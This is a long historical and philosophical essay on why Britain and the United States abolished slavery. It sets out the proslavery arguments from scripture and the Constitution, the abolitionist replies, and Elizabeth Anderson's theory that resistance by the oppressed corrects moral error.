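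Still, argument had weakened the principled case for slavery. Defenders of slavery had long claimed that slaves were captives from just wars who had forfeited their liberty when their captors spared their lives. Brown says that people came to see this as a convenient fiction in the mid-eighteenth century, and Kaufmann and Pape find that principled defenses of slavery died out in Britain after the Somerset case. From then on, the trade's supporters mostly argued that Britain could not afford to lose it.

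The campaigners also found ways to hold people's attention. Brown describes the attack on the slave trade as "making visible what everybody knew but didn't want to think about." If Brown is right, the *Brookes* print worked more by making the trade hard to ignore than by informing people, and its success is better evidence that sympathy expanded than that new facts changed minds. The campaign also benefited because educated people had begun to admire strong feeling, which earlier generations had tried to contain.

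Religion supplied a more urgent motive. Many Dissenters and Anglican evangelicals believed that God punishes whole nations for their sins, and abolitionists explained the loss of the American colonies in 1783 as punishment for slavery. In 1807 the lawyer James Stephen was still telling readers that the source of Britain's troubles lay in Africa and the West Indies. This was an internal critique for anyone who already believed in national punishment and thought slavery a sin. It was powerful because no loss of trade could outweigh the ruin of the country. Most people who admire abolition today would reject the premise that God punished Britain through the American war, yet one of the more effective arguments for abolition depended on it.

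Dissenters also had their own grievances. The law shut them out of the universities and many offices, and the established Church, which benefited from these rules, owned two slave plantations in Barbados. In the West Indies, planters harassed and sometimes killed Dissenting missionaries. Kaufmann and Pape conclude that Dissenters fought slavery as part of a religious struggle over England itself, and that concern for distant strangers would not have moved them to pay so much. There is good evidence of the religious struggle, but it doesn't show that concern for strangers was weak. In 1774 John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, wrote that if the sugar islands could not be farmed without slaves, they would be better left uncultivated forever.

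### The political use of antislavery

Brown attributes the timing mainly to the American Revolution. While the empire held together, its leaders had little reason to raise the subject of slavery, which benefited nearly everyone except the slaves. When they quarreled over America, American patriots blamed British merchants for bringing the slaves, and the British blamed American planters for buying them. Neither side did much about slavery at first, but each expected the accusation to hurt, which makes sense only if both already thought slavery shameful.

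The war also removed an obstacle to abolition. Colonists who had rebelled over the Tea Act, even though it lowered the duty on tea, would hardly have let London tell them how to treat their slaves. After independence, Parliament no longer had to consider their reaction. Defeat also gave British reformers a motive. In *Gunboat Abolitionism*, Blackburn says that part of the ruling class, humiliated in America, came to see abolishing the slave trade as a fitting aim for the empire.

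Brown argues that the war created conditions in which an antislavery movement could form, not that it caused the movement. Among those who joined, Clarkson wanted to make a name for himself, some hoped to strengthen the empire, and others hoped to discredit it. Brown thinks that, with the possible exception of Anthony Benezet, a Quaker teacher in Philadelphia, every abolitionist had some other purpose that mattered at least as much to him as abolition. He does not conclude that they were insincere, but he faults them for seldom asking enslaved people what they wanted. He also points out that one could oppose slavery while believing Africans inferior, as nearly all white abolitionists did.

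Similar political calculations affected the vote of 1807. Napoleon had restored slavery in the French colonies in 1802, so a British politician could support abolition without looking like a revolutionary. The victory at Trafalgar in 1805 had removed the threat of invasion. Blackburn adds that Parliament expected the United States to end slave imports in 1808 and did not want the Americans to get the moral credit. The philosopher Agnes Tam makes national honor of this kind central to her account of abolition. These considerations would have mattered little if the public had seen nothing wrong with the slave trade. The old argument made abolition something a government could take credit for, though it did not determine when reform came.

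### Free labor as the alternative

Nigel Pleasants also thinks the moral case against slavery needed favorable circumstances, specifically the spread of wage labor. In his view, people went along with slavery because they could not see how to do without it, and moral ignorance played little part.

The theory fits the abolition of slavery better than the abolition of the trade. In 1807 Parliament banned the trade and left slavery alone, so planters had no immediate need for wage workers. They needed a substitute for imported captives, and Morgan shows that some of them thought they had one. Planters had begun to feed slaves better and to reward women for raising children, and on some islands more slaves were being born than were dying. So the idea that planters could do without the trade could spread while nearly every planter still considered slavery necessary. To give up slavery as well,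 people had to believe that free workers would grow sugar.

Some abolitionists, including James Ramsay, an Anglican clergyman who had lived in the West Indies, argued that free labor would be more productive than slave labor. Ramsay thought the change would benefit everyone, including planters too attached to slavery to see it. Clarkson more cautiously predicted that ending the trade would force owners to treat their slaves well and use them more efficiently, but he did not say that free workers would be as productive. The available evidence was ambiguous. In the 1780s Joshua Steele banned the whip on his estate in Barbados and paid his enslaved workers, which abolitionists called a noble experiment and his neighbors called a fantasy.

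The optimistic predictions about sugar were wrong. Kaufmann and Pape report that the British public learned from the parliamentary debates over sugar duties in the early 1840s that free labor was less efficient than slave labor. Until 1846 higher duties on foreign sugar protected the free-grown crop, which cost British consumers between £5 million and £5.5 million a year. The British colonies' share of the world's sugar production fell from 55 percent in 1805 to 15 percent in 1850. Their output fell by nearly a quarter in the thirty-five years after 1807, while that of competing slave economies more than tripled. These figures reflect both the end of slave imports and emancipation, so they do not show how much of the fall emancipation caused.

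Lower output also did not mean that free labor was bad for the workers, though by the planters' measure, tons of sugar, it went badly in Jamaica. Gangs under the whip had worked at a pace nobody would choose, and someone who could leave the plantation to grow food for her family might well prefer to. Scanlan describes the abolitionists' hope that freed slaves would become a "peasantry," grateful and respectful of their superiors. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) treats Jamaica and other post-slavery societies as experiments in what free labor could mean, with the freed people disputing the terms.

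The reform thus rested partly on mistaken facts, though their role is easy to exaggerate. Officials and other disinterested observers usually expected abolition to be expensive, and the Sheffield cutlers had said it would cost them money. False hopes probably weakened the opposition more than they created support. Blunden's theory predicts a backlash when such hopes collapse, and a limited one did occur. In 1846 Parliament began to phase out the protective duties, and Britons bought more slave-grown sugar from Cuba and Brazil, which increased the demand for captives there. But Parliament did not restore slavery, and in 1850 it defeated the motion to withdraw the patrols. By then the costs were well known, so this persistence is better evidence of moral commitment than the vote of 1833.

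### Whether abolition would have come anyway

The philosopher William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future*, uses abolition to argue that moral values depend heavily on historical accident and that slavery could have survived into the present. He relies a good deal on Brown's research. Brown called the changes of the nineteenth century "very unlikely" in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He is more guarded in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, where he denies that abolition was inevitable but declines to call it unlikely, though he thinks slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century.

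His main reason is that slavery was normal and profitable. He knows of no slaveholding society that simply decided to give it up. Adam Smith was also pessimistic. In lectures quoted in AdamSmithWorks' *Adam Smith on Slavery*, he called it "allmost impossible" that slavery would ever disappear everywhere, even though he doubted that it made economic sense.

People who think abolition was likely can point out that antislavery opinion had many sources. Quakers, evangelicals and Enlightenment philosophers came to oppose slavery for different reasons, so losing any one person or group might have mattered little. Brown says Britain might still have had an antislavery movement, though a different one, if Clarkson had died of smallpox at six. The movement was also popular once it existed, and Morgan thinks a referendum might have ended the British trade as early as 1788. But Brown concedes that nobody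 can prove whether something else would have made slavery a political issue if the American war had not.

The best evidence would be other countries that abolished slavery on their own. Brown goes too far in saying there were none because every later abolition followed Britain's example or gave way to its power. The New York Review of Books notes that Vermont outlawed slavery in its 1777 constitution, ten years before the London committee met. Kaufmann and Pape attribute about a fifth of the reduction in the Atlantic slave trade to independent French and American decisions. But most of the places that acted early had little to lose. Vermont had few slaves. When Denmark announced in 1792 that it would end its slave trade, the trade was insignificant to the Danish economy, and the government expected Britain and France to act soon.

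The later cases are less helpful for judging whether internal critique drove reform than their number suggests. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbors and burned slave ships, and a few months later Brazil ratified a treaty against the trade. If the British navy had not ended the trade there, we might have learned whether a society making large profits from slavery would give it up by its own reasoning.

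## How American slavery was defended from scripture and the Constitution

The slaveholding states of the American South also made large profits from slavery. Their ministers, lawyers and politicians reasoned about it at length before the Civil War of 1861 to 1865, and most decided that slavery was right. Much of their case was internal critique. They argued from the Bible and the Constitution, which most of their Northern critics also revered, and accused the abolitionists of betraying both.

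Earlier defenders had been less confident. White Southerners of Thomas Jefferson's generation often called slavery a necessary evil, and Jefferson compared it to holding a wolf by the ears. Gale, a reference publisher, places the turning point in 1831. That year William Lloyd Garrison founded an abolitionist newspaper, the *Liberator*, in Boston, and Nat Turner, an enslaved man in Virginia, led a revolt in which sixty whites died. Virginia's legislature debated ending slavery, and the economist Thomas Roderick Dew replied that abolition would ruin the South and that slavery was good for the slaves. Slaveholders who had kept slaves while calling slavery an evil could now be consistent by calling it good. Fear of revolt and cotton profits also pushed them toward this view, so it is hard to say how much abolitionist criticism contributed.

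### The case from the Bible

The antislavery tract *Is Slavery Sanctioned by the Bible?* describes the Bible as "a common armory" from which both sides took their weapons. Thornton Stringfellow, a Baptist minister in Virginia, made one of the fullest proslavery cases in an open letter of 1841, which Documenting the American South, an archive at the University of North Carolina, has republished. He used no soft words for slavery. He defined it as holding a human being without consent as property, to buy and sell, children included, forever. His argument comes down to four premises:

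1. The Bible is a complete guide to right and wrong, so nothing is a sin unless the Bible shows it to be one.
2. God would not approve something sinful in itself, or regulate it without condemning it.
3. God approved slavery in the Old Testament, and the apostles regulated it without condemning it in the New.
4. Slavery in the Bible was the same thing as slavery in America.

If all four premises are true, American slavery is not a sin in itself. Most Northern Protestants accepted the first premise and found the second hard to deny, so Stringfellow spent most of his letter on the third, citing these passages among others.

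| Passage | Content | Stringfellow's use of it |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis 9:25–27 | Noah condemns Canaan to serve his brothers | God decreed slavery before it existed |
| Genesis 16:9 | An angel tells the runaway slave Hagar to go back and submit | God returned a fugitive to a harsh mistress |
| Leviticus 25:44–46 | Israelites may buy foreign slaves and leave them to their children | God wrote hereditary slavery into Israel's constitution |
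| Exodus 21:20–21 | A master who beats a slave escapes punishment if the slave survives a day or two | God allowed severe discipline |
| 1 Corinthians 7:20–21 | Paul tells converts to remain in their condition, though slaves may accept freedom | Conversion gives a slave no right to freedom |
| 1 Peter 2:18 | Servants must obey even harsh masters | A master's cruelty does not cancel the duty |
| 1 Timothy 6:1–5 | Slaves must honor their masters, and Christians should avoid anyone who teaches otherwise | The apostles had already met abolitionists and condemned them |

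The passages do not support slavery equally well. Noah's curse falls on Canaan, and Genesis does not mention Africans or skin color. The passage from Leviticus is much harder to explain away. Some abolitionists claimed that the "servants" of the Old Testament were hired workers, but Stringfellow pointed to the rules for Passover, which exclude hired servants but admit a servant "bought for money" once his master has circumcised him.

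He also used the passages to accuse the abolitionists of abandoning the Bible they professed to follow. He said that anyone who called slavery the greatest sin would have to abhor God for sanctioning it.

The abolitionists' favorite text was the Golden Rule, to do to others as you would have them do to you. They argued that since no slaveholder wanted to be a slave, none should keep one. Stringfellow replied that Jesus had introduced no new principle. He said the rule meant the same as "love thy neighbor as thyself," which comes from Leviticus, the same book that permits the Israelites to buy slaves. If the rule conflicted with that permission, he argued, Jesus must have expected his disciples to "spy out a discrepancy" that God had never seen. Stringfellow added that if the rule abolished slavery, it would also abolish every other inequality, including a husband's authority over his wife,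 which few of his readers would have accepted.

Thornwell, South Carolina's leading Presbyterian theologian, gave a more sophisticated answer in *The Rights and the Duties of Masters*, an 1850 sermon at the opening of a church for black worshippers in Charleston. He objected that the Golden Rule cannot mean giving people whatever we would want in their place, because then no judge could sentence a criminal, and every rich man would have to share his wealth equally with his poor neighbors. He concluded that it must mean giving them what we could reasonably expect in their place, so a master should treat his slaves as he would have a right to be treated if he were a slave. Thornwell's objection is a good one, but his conclusion assumes that slavery is legitimate. An abolitionist would say that a slave has a right to be set free. The Golden Rule could not settle the matter because the two sides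 disagreed about what a slave could reasonably expect.

Thornwell also defended a milder form of slavery than Stringfellow did. He denied that anyone can own another person. The master's right, he said, is "not to the man, but to his labour," and a slave differs from a free worker only in working by command instead of by contract. He wanted laws to protect slaves' rights. His definition probably does not fit Southern slavery, because a master could inherit a lifelong right to another person's labor, enforce it with a whip and sell it to a stranger, and such a right differs little from owning the person.

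When critics argued that slavery violates the spirit of the gospel, Thornwell agreed that there will be no slavery in heaven. But he said slavery had come into the world with sin, like poverty and disease, and that until sin was gone, abolishing slavery might be as hopeless as abolishing death. He acknowledged that the civilized world was almost unanimous against him, and appealed to "the more impartial verdict" of later generations.

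### The abolitionists' replies

The most courteous debate was between two Baptist ministers, Richard Fuller, a South Carolina slaveholder, and Francis Wayland, the president of Brown University. Roberts recounts in *Scripture in the Public Forum* that they exchanged public letters from November 1844, each addressing the other as "My Dear Brother" and treating the Bible as the final authority. Neither persuaded the other, and in May 1845 Southern Baptists split the denomination by founding their own convention.

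Fuller said he lamented slavery, but he held that something God sanctioned in the Old Testament and permitted in the New could not be a sin. In his fourth letter (*To the Rev. Richard Fuller D. D*, Christian Reflector), Wayland granted that the Hebrews held slaves and that Moses made laws about it. But he rejected Fuller's inference, which he said needs the premise that whatever God sanctioned among the Hebrews, he sanctions for all people at all times. Moses also allowed polygamy and divorce. When the Pharisees asked Jesus about divorce, he told them that Moses had permitted it because of their hard hearts and that it had not been so from the beginning. God had therefore tolerated a wrong for a time. Wayland concluded that God reveals his will gradually and does not hold people guilty for breaking a law he has not yet shown them.

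Bledsoe, a proslavery mathematician at the University of Virginia, called this a caricature, since Southerners defended slavery for some people and not for everyone. A better objection would have been that Fuller did not need a premise about all people at all times. Wayland had said that slavery is wrong always and everywhere, so one case in which God approved of it would refute him. Wayland could still answer that God can permit something without approving of it, as the example of divorce shows. But the comparison is weakened by the fact that Jesus openly withdrew the permission to divorce, while, as Stringfellow stressed, no verse withdraws the permission to hold slaves.

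Wayland's second argument, better suited to literal readers, was that if the law of Moses justifies slavery, it does so only within the limits Moses set. Under that law, a master who knocked out a slave's tooth had to free him. Deuteronomy 23:15–16 forbade the Hebrews to return a runaway slave, whereas American law required it. Wayland asked how long slavery could survive in a country that obeyed that verse. This argument used the same kind of evidence as Stringfellow's and did not appeal to the spirit of the gospel. But it was a case against the South's slave laws, which Fuller also wanted to improve, and did not prove that slavery is wrong in itself.

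Other abolitionists thought Wayland had conceded too much. In *A Review of the "Correspondence" of Messrs. Fuller & Wayland* (1847), Grosvenor complained that anyone who admits that God directed the Hebrews to hold slaves has practically surrendered. He found Fuller, the slaveholder, more consistent than Wayland, because Fuller accepted that if slavery were a sin, masters would have to give it up at once and slaves would have a duty to escape. Grosvenor himself criticized Fuller's comparison of a master to a father. He argued that God makes it plain who is whose father, but nobody can tell from the Bible who is whose master. If a planter may simply claim a man's labor, he reasoned, anyone else may claim the planter's.

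### Why the replies looked weaker

The historian Mark Noll begins *Battle for the Bible* (2006) in Cincinnati in October 1845, where two theologians debated the Bible and slavery for eight hours a day over four days. He thinks the proslavery reading of the Bible convinced most white Southerners and many Northerners.

Part of Noll's explanation is that American Protestants believed any sensible person could open the Bible and understand it. Defenders of slavery could point to a verse, while abolitionists usually had to explain why it did not mean what it seemed to mean, or appeal to the Bible as a whole. The Philadelphia minister Albert Barnes made the second kind of argument in *The Church and Slavery*, writing that his religion opposed slavery "in its whole spirit and tendency." The Christian Century's review of Noll's book gives two reasons why such appeals met with suspicion. People feared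 that if interpreters could set aside one plain text, they could set aside any other, and they disliked the idea of ordinary believers needing a theologian to tell them what the Bible meant. Some abolitionists shared this dislike. Gerrit Smith, one of the movement's main donors, said that religion was too simple to require a seminary.

Suspicion easily became an accusation of bad faith. Preach the Story's *The Civil War as a Theological Crisis* quotes Noll on a minister named Van Dyke, who found the biblical support for slavery so clear that he thought abolitionists must be scoffing at the Bible. The accusation had some truth in the case of Garrison, who by the mid-1840s openly denied that the Bible was infallible. This let him ignore Leviticus, but it meant giving up the premise he shared with the people he needed to persuade.

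Noll's other reason is racism. A literal reader had a strong reply to the fourth premise, since the slaves in the Bible belonged to many peoples and nothing in Leviticus reserves slavery for Africans. If the passage justified slavery in Charleston, it would have justified enslaving white people there too. According to Christianity Today's *Both Read the Same Bible* (2008), Noll argues that whites in both regions assumed that slavery in the Bible meant black slavery, and that the reply could have succeeded only with readers who had largely overcome racial prejudice. Black Christians did not share the assumption. Patheos' *Slavery and ‘the question of how to interpret the Bible’* points out that Noll mentions only briefly that they had no such dispute among themselves.

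### The Constitution

Three clauses of the Constitution of 1787 concerned slavery, though the word "slave" does not appear in the document. The first counted three-fifths of all "other Persons" toward a state's seats in the House of Representatives, which gave the slave states more seats than their free population would have. The second prevented Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808. The third required the return of anyone "held to Service or Labour" in one state who escaped to another.

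In 1857, the Supreme Court ruled seven to two against Dred Scott, an enslaved man who had sued for his freedom after his owner took him to live in Illinois and a federal territory, both of which banned slavery. Chief Justice Roger Taney held that Scott could not sue in federal court because he was not a citizen under the Constitution. Taney argued that no descendant of African slaves could be a citizen because the founders' generation believed that black people had "no rights which the white man was bound to respect." He also held that slaves were property under the Fifth Amendment, so Congress could not ban slavery from the territories.

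The Declaration of Independence says that all men are created equal, and Taney admitted that these words seem to cover everyone. But he argued that if the signers had meant to include Africans, their conduct would have been "utterly and flagrantly inconsistent" with their principles. Since they were honorable men, he reasoned, they cannot have meant it. Abolitionists pointed to the same inconsistency but concluded that the founders' practice was wrong, not that their principle excluded Africans. Justice Benjamin Curtis showed in dissent that Taney's history was poor. Free black men could vote in five states when the states ratified the Constitution, so some of the people who adopted it were black.

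Garrison had long agreed with Taney's side that the Constitution protected slavery. He called the document "a covenant with death," wanted the North to leave the Union, and burned a copy in public in 1854. His ally Wendell Phillips supported this reading of the Constitution with James Madison's notes of the 1787 convention, which record the delegates bargaining over slavery.

Lysander Spooner, a Massachusetts lawyer, argued the opposite in *The Unconstitutionality of Slavery* (1845). He said courts should take a law's words in their ordinary sense, prefer an innocent meaning, and require very clear language before concluding that a law takes away natural rights. By these rules, the "other Persons" could be resident foreigners, and those "held to Service or Labour" could be apprentices. Spooner held that the delegates' private intentions did not matter, because the public had ratified only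 the text. Phillips answered that everyone in 1787 knew what the words referred to. He was surely right, though Spooner's argument was about how a court should read them.

Defenders of slavery took the Bible literally and read the Constitution by its framers' supposed intentions, while abolitionists who followed Spooner and Barnes read the Constitution literally and the Bible by its supposed intent. Many people seem to have chosen whichever method gave them the answer they wanted. Garrison and Phillips were exceptions, since they accepted a reading of the Constitution that made their own task harder.

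Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery and become the movement's most famous speaker, at first agreed with Garrison. In 1851 he announced that he had changed his mind after studying Spooner and others. He now thought the Constitution could "be wielded in behalf of emancipation," as Gale quotes him. He later argued that even the three-fifths clause favored freedom, because a state that freed its slaves would gain representation. Douglass also had practical reasons to adopt the new reading. It allowed abolitionists to vote and run for office with a clear conscience, and Gerrit Smith, who held it, was helping to pay for Douglass's newspaper. The new reading did not change his view of slavery, which he had always opposed.

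### Which belief each side gave up

No one can consistently believe that all men have a right to liberty, that Africans are men, and that enslaving Africans is permissible. Abolitionists resolved the contradiction by rejecting the third belief, while slavery's defenders resolved it in several other ways.

Josiah Nott, a physician in Mobile, Alabama, attacked the second belief. In *Types of Mankind* (1854), he and George Gliddon used skull measurements and ancient Egyptian pictures to argue that the races were separate species with separate origins. They still called Africans human, but denied that all humans share the common nature on which a common right to liberty might rest. Abraham Lincoln answered this sort of reasoning in a private note of about 1854. He argued that if lighter skin gives one man a right to enslave another, he must be a slave to the first man he meets whose skin is lighter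 than his, and that the same applies to intelligence. A follower of Nott could answer that the line runs between races, not individuals, but he would then need a reason for drawing it there.

Many proslavery ministers rejected the claim that Africans were not descended from Adam, because the Christian account of sin and salvation would then not apply to them. Thornwell told his Charleston audience that "the Negro is of one blood with ourselves" and that denying it would have deserved God's curse. The biblical and scientific defenses of slavery therefore contradicted each other. The contradiction did little to weaken slavery, since slaveholders could use whichever defense they found convincing.

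John C. Calhoun, a senator from South Carolina, said in a speech of 1848 that there was "not a word of truth" in the claim that all men are born free and equal. He argued that infants are born, not men, and that infants are not free. Elsewhere he called liberty "a reward to be earned." Alexander Stephens, the vice president of the Confederacy, was more explicit in Savannah in March 1861. He said that Jefferson's generation had thought slavery wrong because it assumed that the races were equal, and that the new government rested on the opposite idea. Of the abolitionists he said, "Their conclusions are right if their premises were." Stephens accepted that the consistency argument was valid but rejected its premise that the races were equal.

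Thornwell kept versions of all three beliefs by denying that they conflict. He derived rights from duties, and duties from a person's place in society. In his view, everyone has the rights needed to serve God, but liberty, like citizenship, belongs only to people in some positions. Women and children also lacked the rights of citizens, and few of his listeners wanted women to vote, so the principle of judging like cases alike supported his argument.

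In *Cannibals All!* (1857), the Virginia lawyer George Fitzhugh went further and accused Northerners of inconsistency, because they condemned masters for living off other people's labor but did the same themselves. He argued that if slavery was wrong, wage labor was worse, because an employer paid as little as he could and owed his workers nothing when they were old or sick, whereas a master had to feed his slaves all their lives.

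Some Northern labor radicals responded by condemning wage labor as well. Fitzhugh himself concluded that slavery was right, in principle for whites too, which embarrassed other Southerners. Most Northerners answered that the cases differed, because a mill worker could quit and nobody could sell her children. Lincoln remarked that however many books people wrote to prove slavery a very good thing, nobody ever asked to become a slave. Fitzhugh's comparison shows that factory workers had real grievances, but it doesn't justify slavery.

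### Anderson's diagnosis

Anderson (2015), in *Moral bias and corrective practices*, uses this history as evidence against the usual methods of moral philosophy, arguing that three of them failed. Abstract principles such as the Golden Rule did not settle the debate because people disagreed about how to apply them. Role reversal, or imagining oneself in another's place, failed for a similar reason, as Thornwell's example of the judge shows. Reflective equilibrium did not clearly favor the abolitionists, because many white abolitionists shared their opponents' belief in black inferiority and in the authority of the Bible.

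In the Prindle Institute for Ethics interview *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), Anderson explains that her subject is what people owe each other. She approaches it as a contractualist, someone who thinks, roughly, that moral principles are rules people could justify to one another. On that view, the exchange between Fuller and Wayland was obviously defective because they discussed at length what slaves were owed without any slave taking part.

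Her account fits the surviving arguments well. Proslavery writers knew the arguments from the Golden Rule and role reversal and had answers ready. But the South was a poor test of what argument can do. After copies of an antislavery pamphlet by David Walker, a free black man, turned up in Savannah in 1829, Georgia made it a capital crime to circulate writings meant to stir up revolt, and other states passed similar laws. Afterward, most Southern whites heard the abolitionist case mainly from its opponents. Before then, the appeal to principle had persuaded some people, though not many, to make large sacrifices. In 1791 Robert Carter, one of Virginia's richest planters, began freeing more than 450 slaves, mostly for religious reasons.

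Anderson also draws a general conclusion from one country, and from slaveholders, the people there who were hardest to persuade. A method that fails with them can still work on people with less at stake, which makes the Northern states an important case.

### Northern opinion and the war

Slavery had once been legal in the North too. Pennsylvania passed a gradual emancipation law in 1780, and its preamble presents the law as a way to share the freedom Americans were winning from Britain. An argument from consistency also worked in Massachusetts, where the chief justice told a jury in 1783 that slavery conflicted with the state's new constitution, which declared all men "born free and equal." New York, which had about 21,000 slaves in 1790, passed its own gradual emancipation law in 1799. None of these states depended on slavery as South Carolina did, and gradual laws put much of the cost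 of emancipation on the enslaved, who stayed in service for years.

Northerners could oppose slavery in their own states and still be hostile to abolitionists. In the 1830s Northern mobs attacked them, and in 1837 a mob in Illinois killed the newspaper editor Elijah Lovejoy. From 1836 to 1844 Congress refused to discuss antislavery petitions. The first antislavery party won about 7,000 votes in the presidential election of 1840. Its successor won about a tenth of the national vote in 1848, and in 1860 Lincoln won nearly 40 percent nationally and a majority in the free states.

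These votes show a large change, but not all of it was moral. Lincoln's Republicans promised only to stop slavery from spreading, and many of them wanted the western territories for white settlers. Events and stories also helped persuade Northerners. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required them to help catch runaways, and Harriet Beecher Stowe's novel *Uncle Tom's Cabin* sold about 300,000 copies in the United States in its first year. Still, many Northerners opposed the spread of slavery because they thought slavery was wrong. Anderson's three methods may have had more effect in the North than she allows, though we cannot measure their effect from voting totals.

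The change in opinion was not going to end slavery soon. In March 1861, after seven Southern states had seceded, Congress approved a constitutional amendment that would have permanently barred Congress from abolishing slavery in any state. The states never ratified it. Less than four years later, Congress approved the amendment that abolished slavery nationwide. The war had made emancipation useful. Lincoln defended his 1863 proclamation as a military measure, and nearly 180,000 black soldiers fought for the Union. Even so, the abolition amendment failed in the House in June 1864 and passed only the following January. Internet Monk's *When America Believed In the Bible Alone* (2014) quotes Noll's judgment that the quarrel over the Bible had become a crisis "that only bullets, not arguments, could resolve."

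Arguments against slavery nevertheless helped bring on the war. The Southern states seceded because voters who thought slavery was wrong had helped elect a president. If moral criticism contributed indirectly to abolition, it did so partly by frightening slaveholders into a war they lost, which is not how the abolitionists had expected to succeed.

Delaware's history suggests what might have happened without a war. The state had fewer than 1,800 slaves in 1860, most of its black residents were already free, and it stayed in the Union. Lincoln offered to pay its slaveholders for emancipation, but his supporters there could not get enough votes. Little money was at stake, and free labor was plainly workable, yet opponents warned that emancipation would lead to racial equality. In February 1865 the legislature rejected the abolition amendment, which took effect in Delaware only because enough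 other states ratified it that December.

The argument over the Bible also continued after the South's defeat. In 1867 the Virginia theologian Robert Dabney published a book defending slavery from scripture, using many of the passages Stringfellow had cited.

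## Whether resistance by the oppressed corrects moral error

Elizabeth Anderson's explanation of why argument failed to end slavery in the American South is roughly that its defenders could get by with weak answers, because the people they enslaved had no power to reject them. Her theory of moral reform starts from this explanation. She thinks the powerful correct their moral errors mainly when the people they wrong resist.

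### How resistance is supposed to work

The theory has four steps.

1. Unaccountable power biases moral judgment. Anderson (2024), in *Challenges to Creating an Egalitarian Society*, calls power arbitrary when those who hold it do not have to answer to the people subject to it. Someone who always gets his way has little occasion to learn the difference between what he wants and what is right.
2. Argument alone does not remove the bias. As Tam explains in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, which sets out the theory before criticizing it, powerful people bend the principle or the facts until the principle no longer applies to them, often without noticing.
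3. Contention forces them to respond. Anderson told the Prindle Institute for Ethics that segregationists were happy to set aside a table and let people talk forever. A strike or a boycott is harder to ignore.
4. The conduct of the oppressed is evidence. Against the claim that slaves were better off than Northern workers, Anderson points out that slaves kept escaping to the North, while no stream of free workers went south asking to be enslaved.

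She compares contention to the blind trials that protect medical research from wishful thinking. Both give us more reason to trust a conclusion without guaranteeing that it is true.

Escapes show that slaves were not content, but they do not by themselves show that slavery was unjust, since convicts also try to escape from prison. The fourth step therefore also needs Anderson's contractualist premise that moral rules must be acceptable to everyone living under them, which a slaveholder could reject. But a slaveholder who defended slavery by claiming that his slaves were happy could not so easily dismiss their escapes, which gave his critics new evidence to argue against him from his own values.

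### Condorcet's fifty years

Anderson's example of biased judgment is Nicolas de Condorcet, a French philosopher who helped found an abolitionist society. Bergès, in *Slavery, the French Revolution and Condorcet's Childhood Argument*, examines the book he published against slavery in 1781. Condorcet held that nobody can acquire a right over another person, that slaveholders were criminals, and that they deserved no compensation. But he also thought slavery had damaged its victims so badly that, like children, they could not yet use their freedom without harming themselves or others. He therefore proposed a timetable:

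- Children born after the law passed would become free at 35.
- Those under 15 when it passed would become free at 40.
- Everyone older could choose, on reaching 50, between staying with their master and moving to an institution that would feed them.

Condorcet calculated that lifelong slavery would end after fifty years. Bergès doubts that many of the enslaved would have lived long enough to be freed.

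In the interview with the Prindle Institute for Ethics, Anderson points out that he wanted women to have equal rights immediately, because the law was violating their rights. He said the law violated slaves' rights too, but he accepted decades of delay for them. Anderson infers from this difference that he was biased.

Some of his reasons for delay did not apply to women in Paris. Freed people would own no houses or tools, and he feared that masters would take revenge, even beating pregnant women until they miscarried. These dangers were real, but they were reasons to provide land and protection, and he could have proposed asking the enslaved whether they would rather take the risk. He addressed his preface to the enslaved, telling them he knew they would never read it. Yet he recognized a similar failing in the planters, comparing their belief that they treated slaves well to that of horse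 owners, who judge their own kindness without the horse's opinion.

It is less clear that only contention could have corrected Condorcet. In 1824 Elizabeth Heyrick, an English abolitionist, compared this sort of reasoning to keeping a sick man in a plague house until he is able to enjoy fresh air. She argued that it was inconsistent to blame slavery for the damage and then prolong slavery as the cure. Heyrick was no more accountable to enslaved people than Condorcet had been, yet she avoided his error, so unaccountable power evidently makes such errors likely but not inevitable. The leaders of the British campaign took about six years to adopt her demand for immediate emancipation.

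### Revolts in Saint-Domingue, Demerara and Jamaica

If resistance corrects moral error, slave revolts should have weakened the belief that slaves were unfit for freedom. Revolts that only made slavery more expensive could have left that belief intact, and the reform might then not have outlasted the pressure.

In May 1791 France's National Assembly adopted a harsher version of Condorcet's view. It described the enslaved as being in "a state of prolonged minority" under their masters' family government, and according to Bergès it did not expect them to ever outgrow it. Three months later the slaves of Saint-Domingue revolted. By 1793 France was also fighting Britain and Spain there, and its commissioner declared the slaves in the north free, largely to win their support. In February 1794 the government in Paris abolished slavery in every French colony, immediately and without compensation.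 Jean-Baptiste Belley, one of the deputies from Saint-Domingue, had once been a slave.

The revolt achieved more in thirty months than Condorcet had hoped for in fifty years, but most of the evidence suggests that it changed France's incentives more than its moral views. The revolutionary leader Georges Danton welcomed the decree as a blow to the English. Once peace with Britain let Napoleon send an army across the Atlantic, he set about restoring slavery, and only defeat stopped him in Saint-Domingue, which became independent as Haiti in 1804. In 1825 France made Haiti promise 150 million francs to compensate the former planters, which it would hardly have done if it had come to share Condorcet's view of slaveholders.

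British abolitionists and officials drew an unhelpful lesson from the Haitian Revolution. According to Booth's *A New System of Restraint* (2023), they regarded it as a chaotic and bloody catastrophe, which convinced them that emancipation had to be orderly. Anderson's 2024 lecture helps explain this reaction by distinguishing stereotypes of incompetence, which lead people to treat a group like children, from stereotypes of menace, which lead people to fear and hate it. A successful revolt is excellent evidence that a group is competent, but frightened observers can easily take it as proof that the group is menacing.

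The rebels in Demerara, a British colony in South America, gave less excuse for fear. In August 1823 about ten thousand enslaved people rose there, believing that the king had freed them and that the planters were hiding it. They locked up their masters and killed very few whites. Colonial forces killed some two hundred rebels. A court sentenced John Smith, a white missionary, to death for his supposed part in the revolt, and he died in prison before a reprieve arrived. Much of the outrage in Britain was about Smith.

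Similarly, in Jamaica, tens of thousands of slaves led by the Baptist deacon Samuel Sharpe stopped work on Christmas Day 1831, as Scanlan describes in *Slaves and Peasants in the Era of Emancipation*. Fires began two days later. After a week of fighting, the authorities executed several hundred people, and one missionary guessed that the militia had murdered as many as two thousand more. In Scanlan's account, a second wave of violence, this time against white Baptist and Methodist missionaries, forced Parliament to act, because the planters had shown that nobody could trust them and because violence might break out again on the island. Parliament voted for emancipation in 1833.

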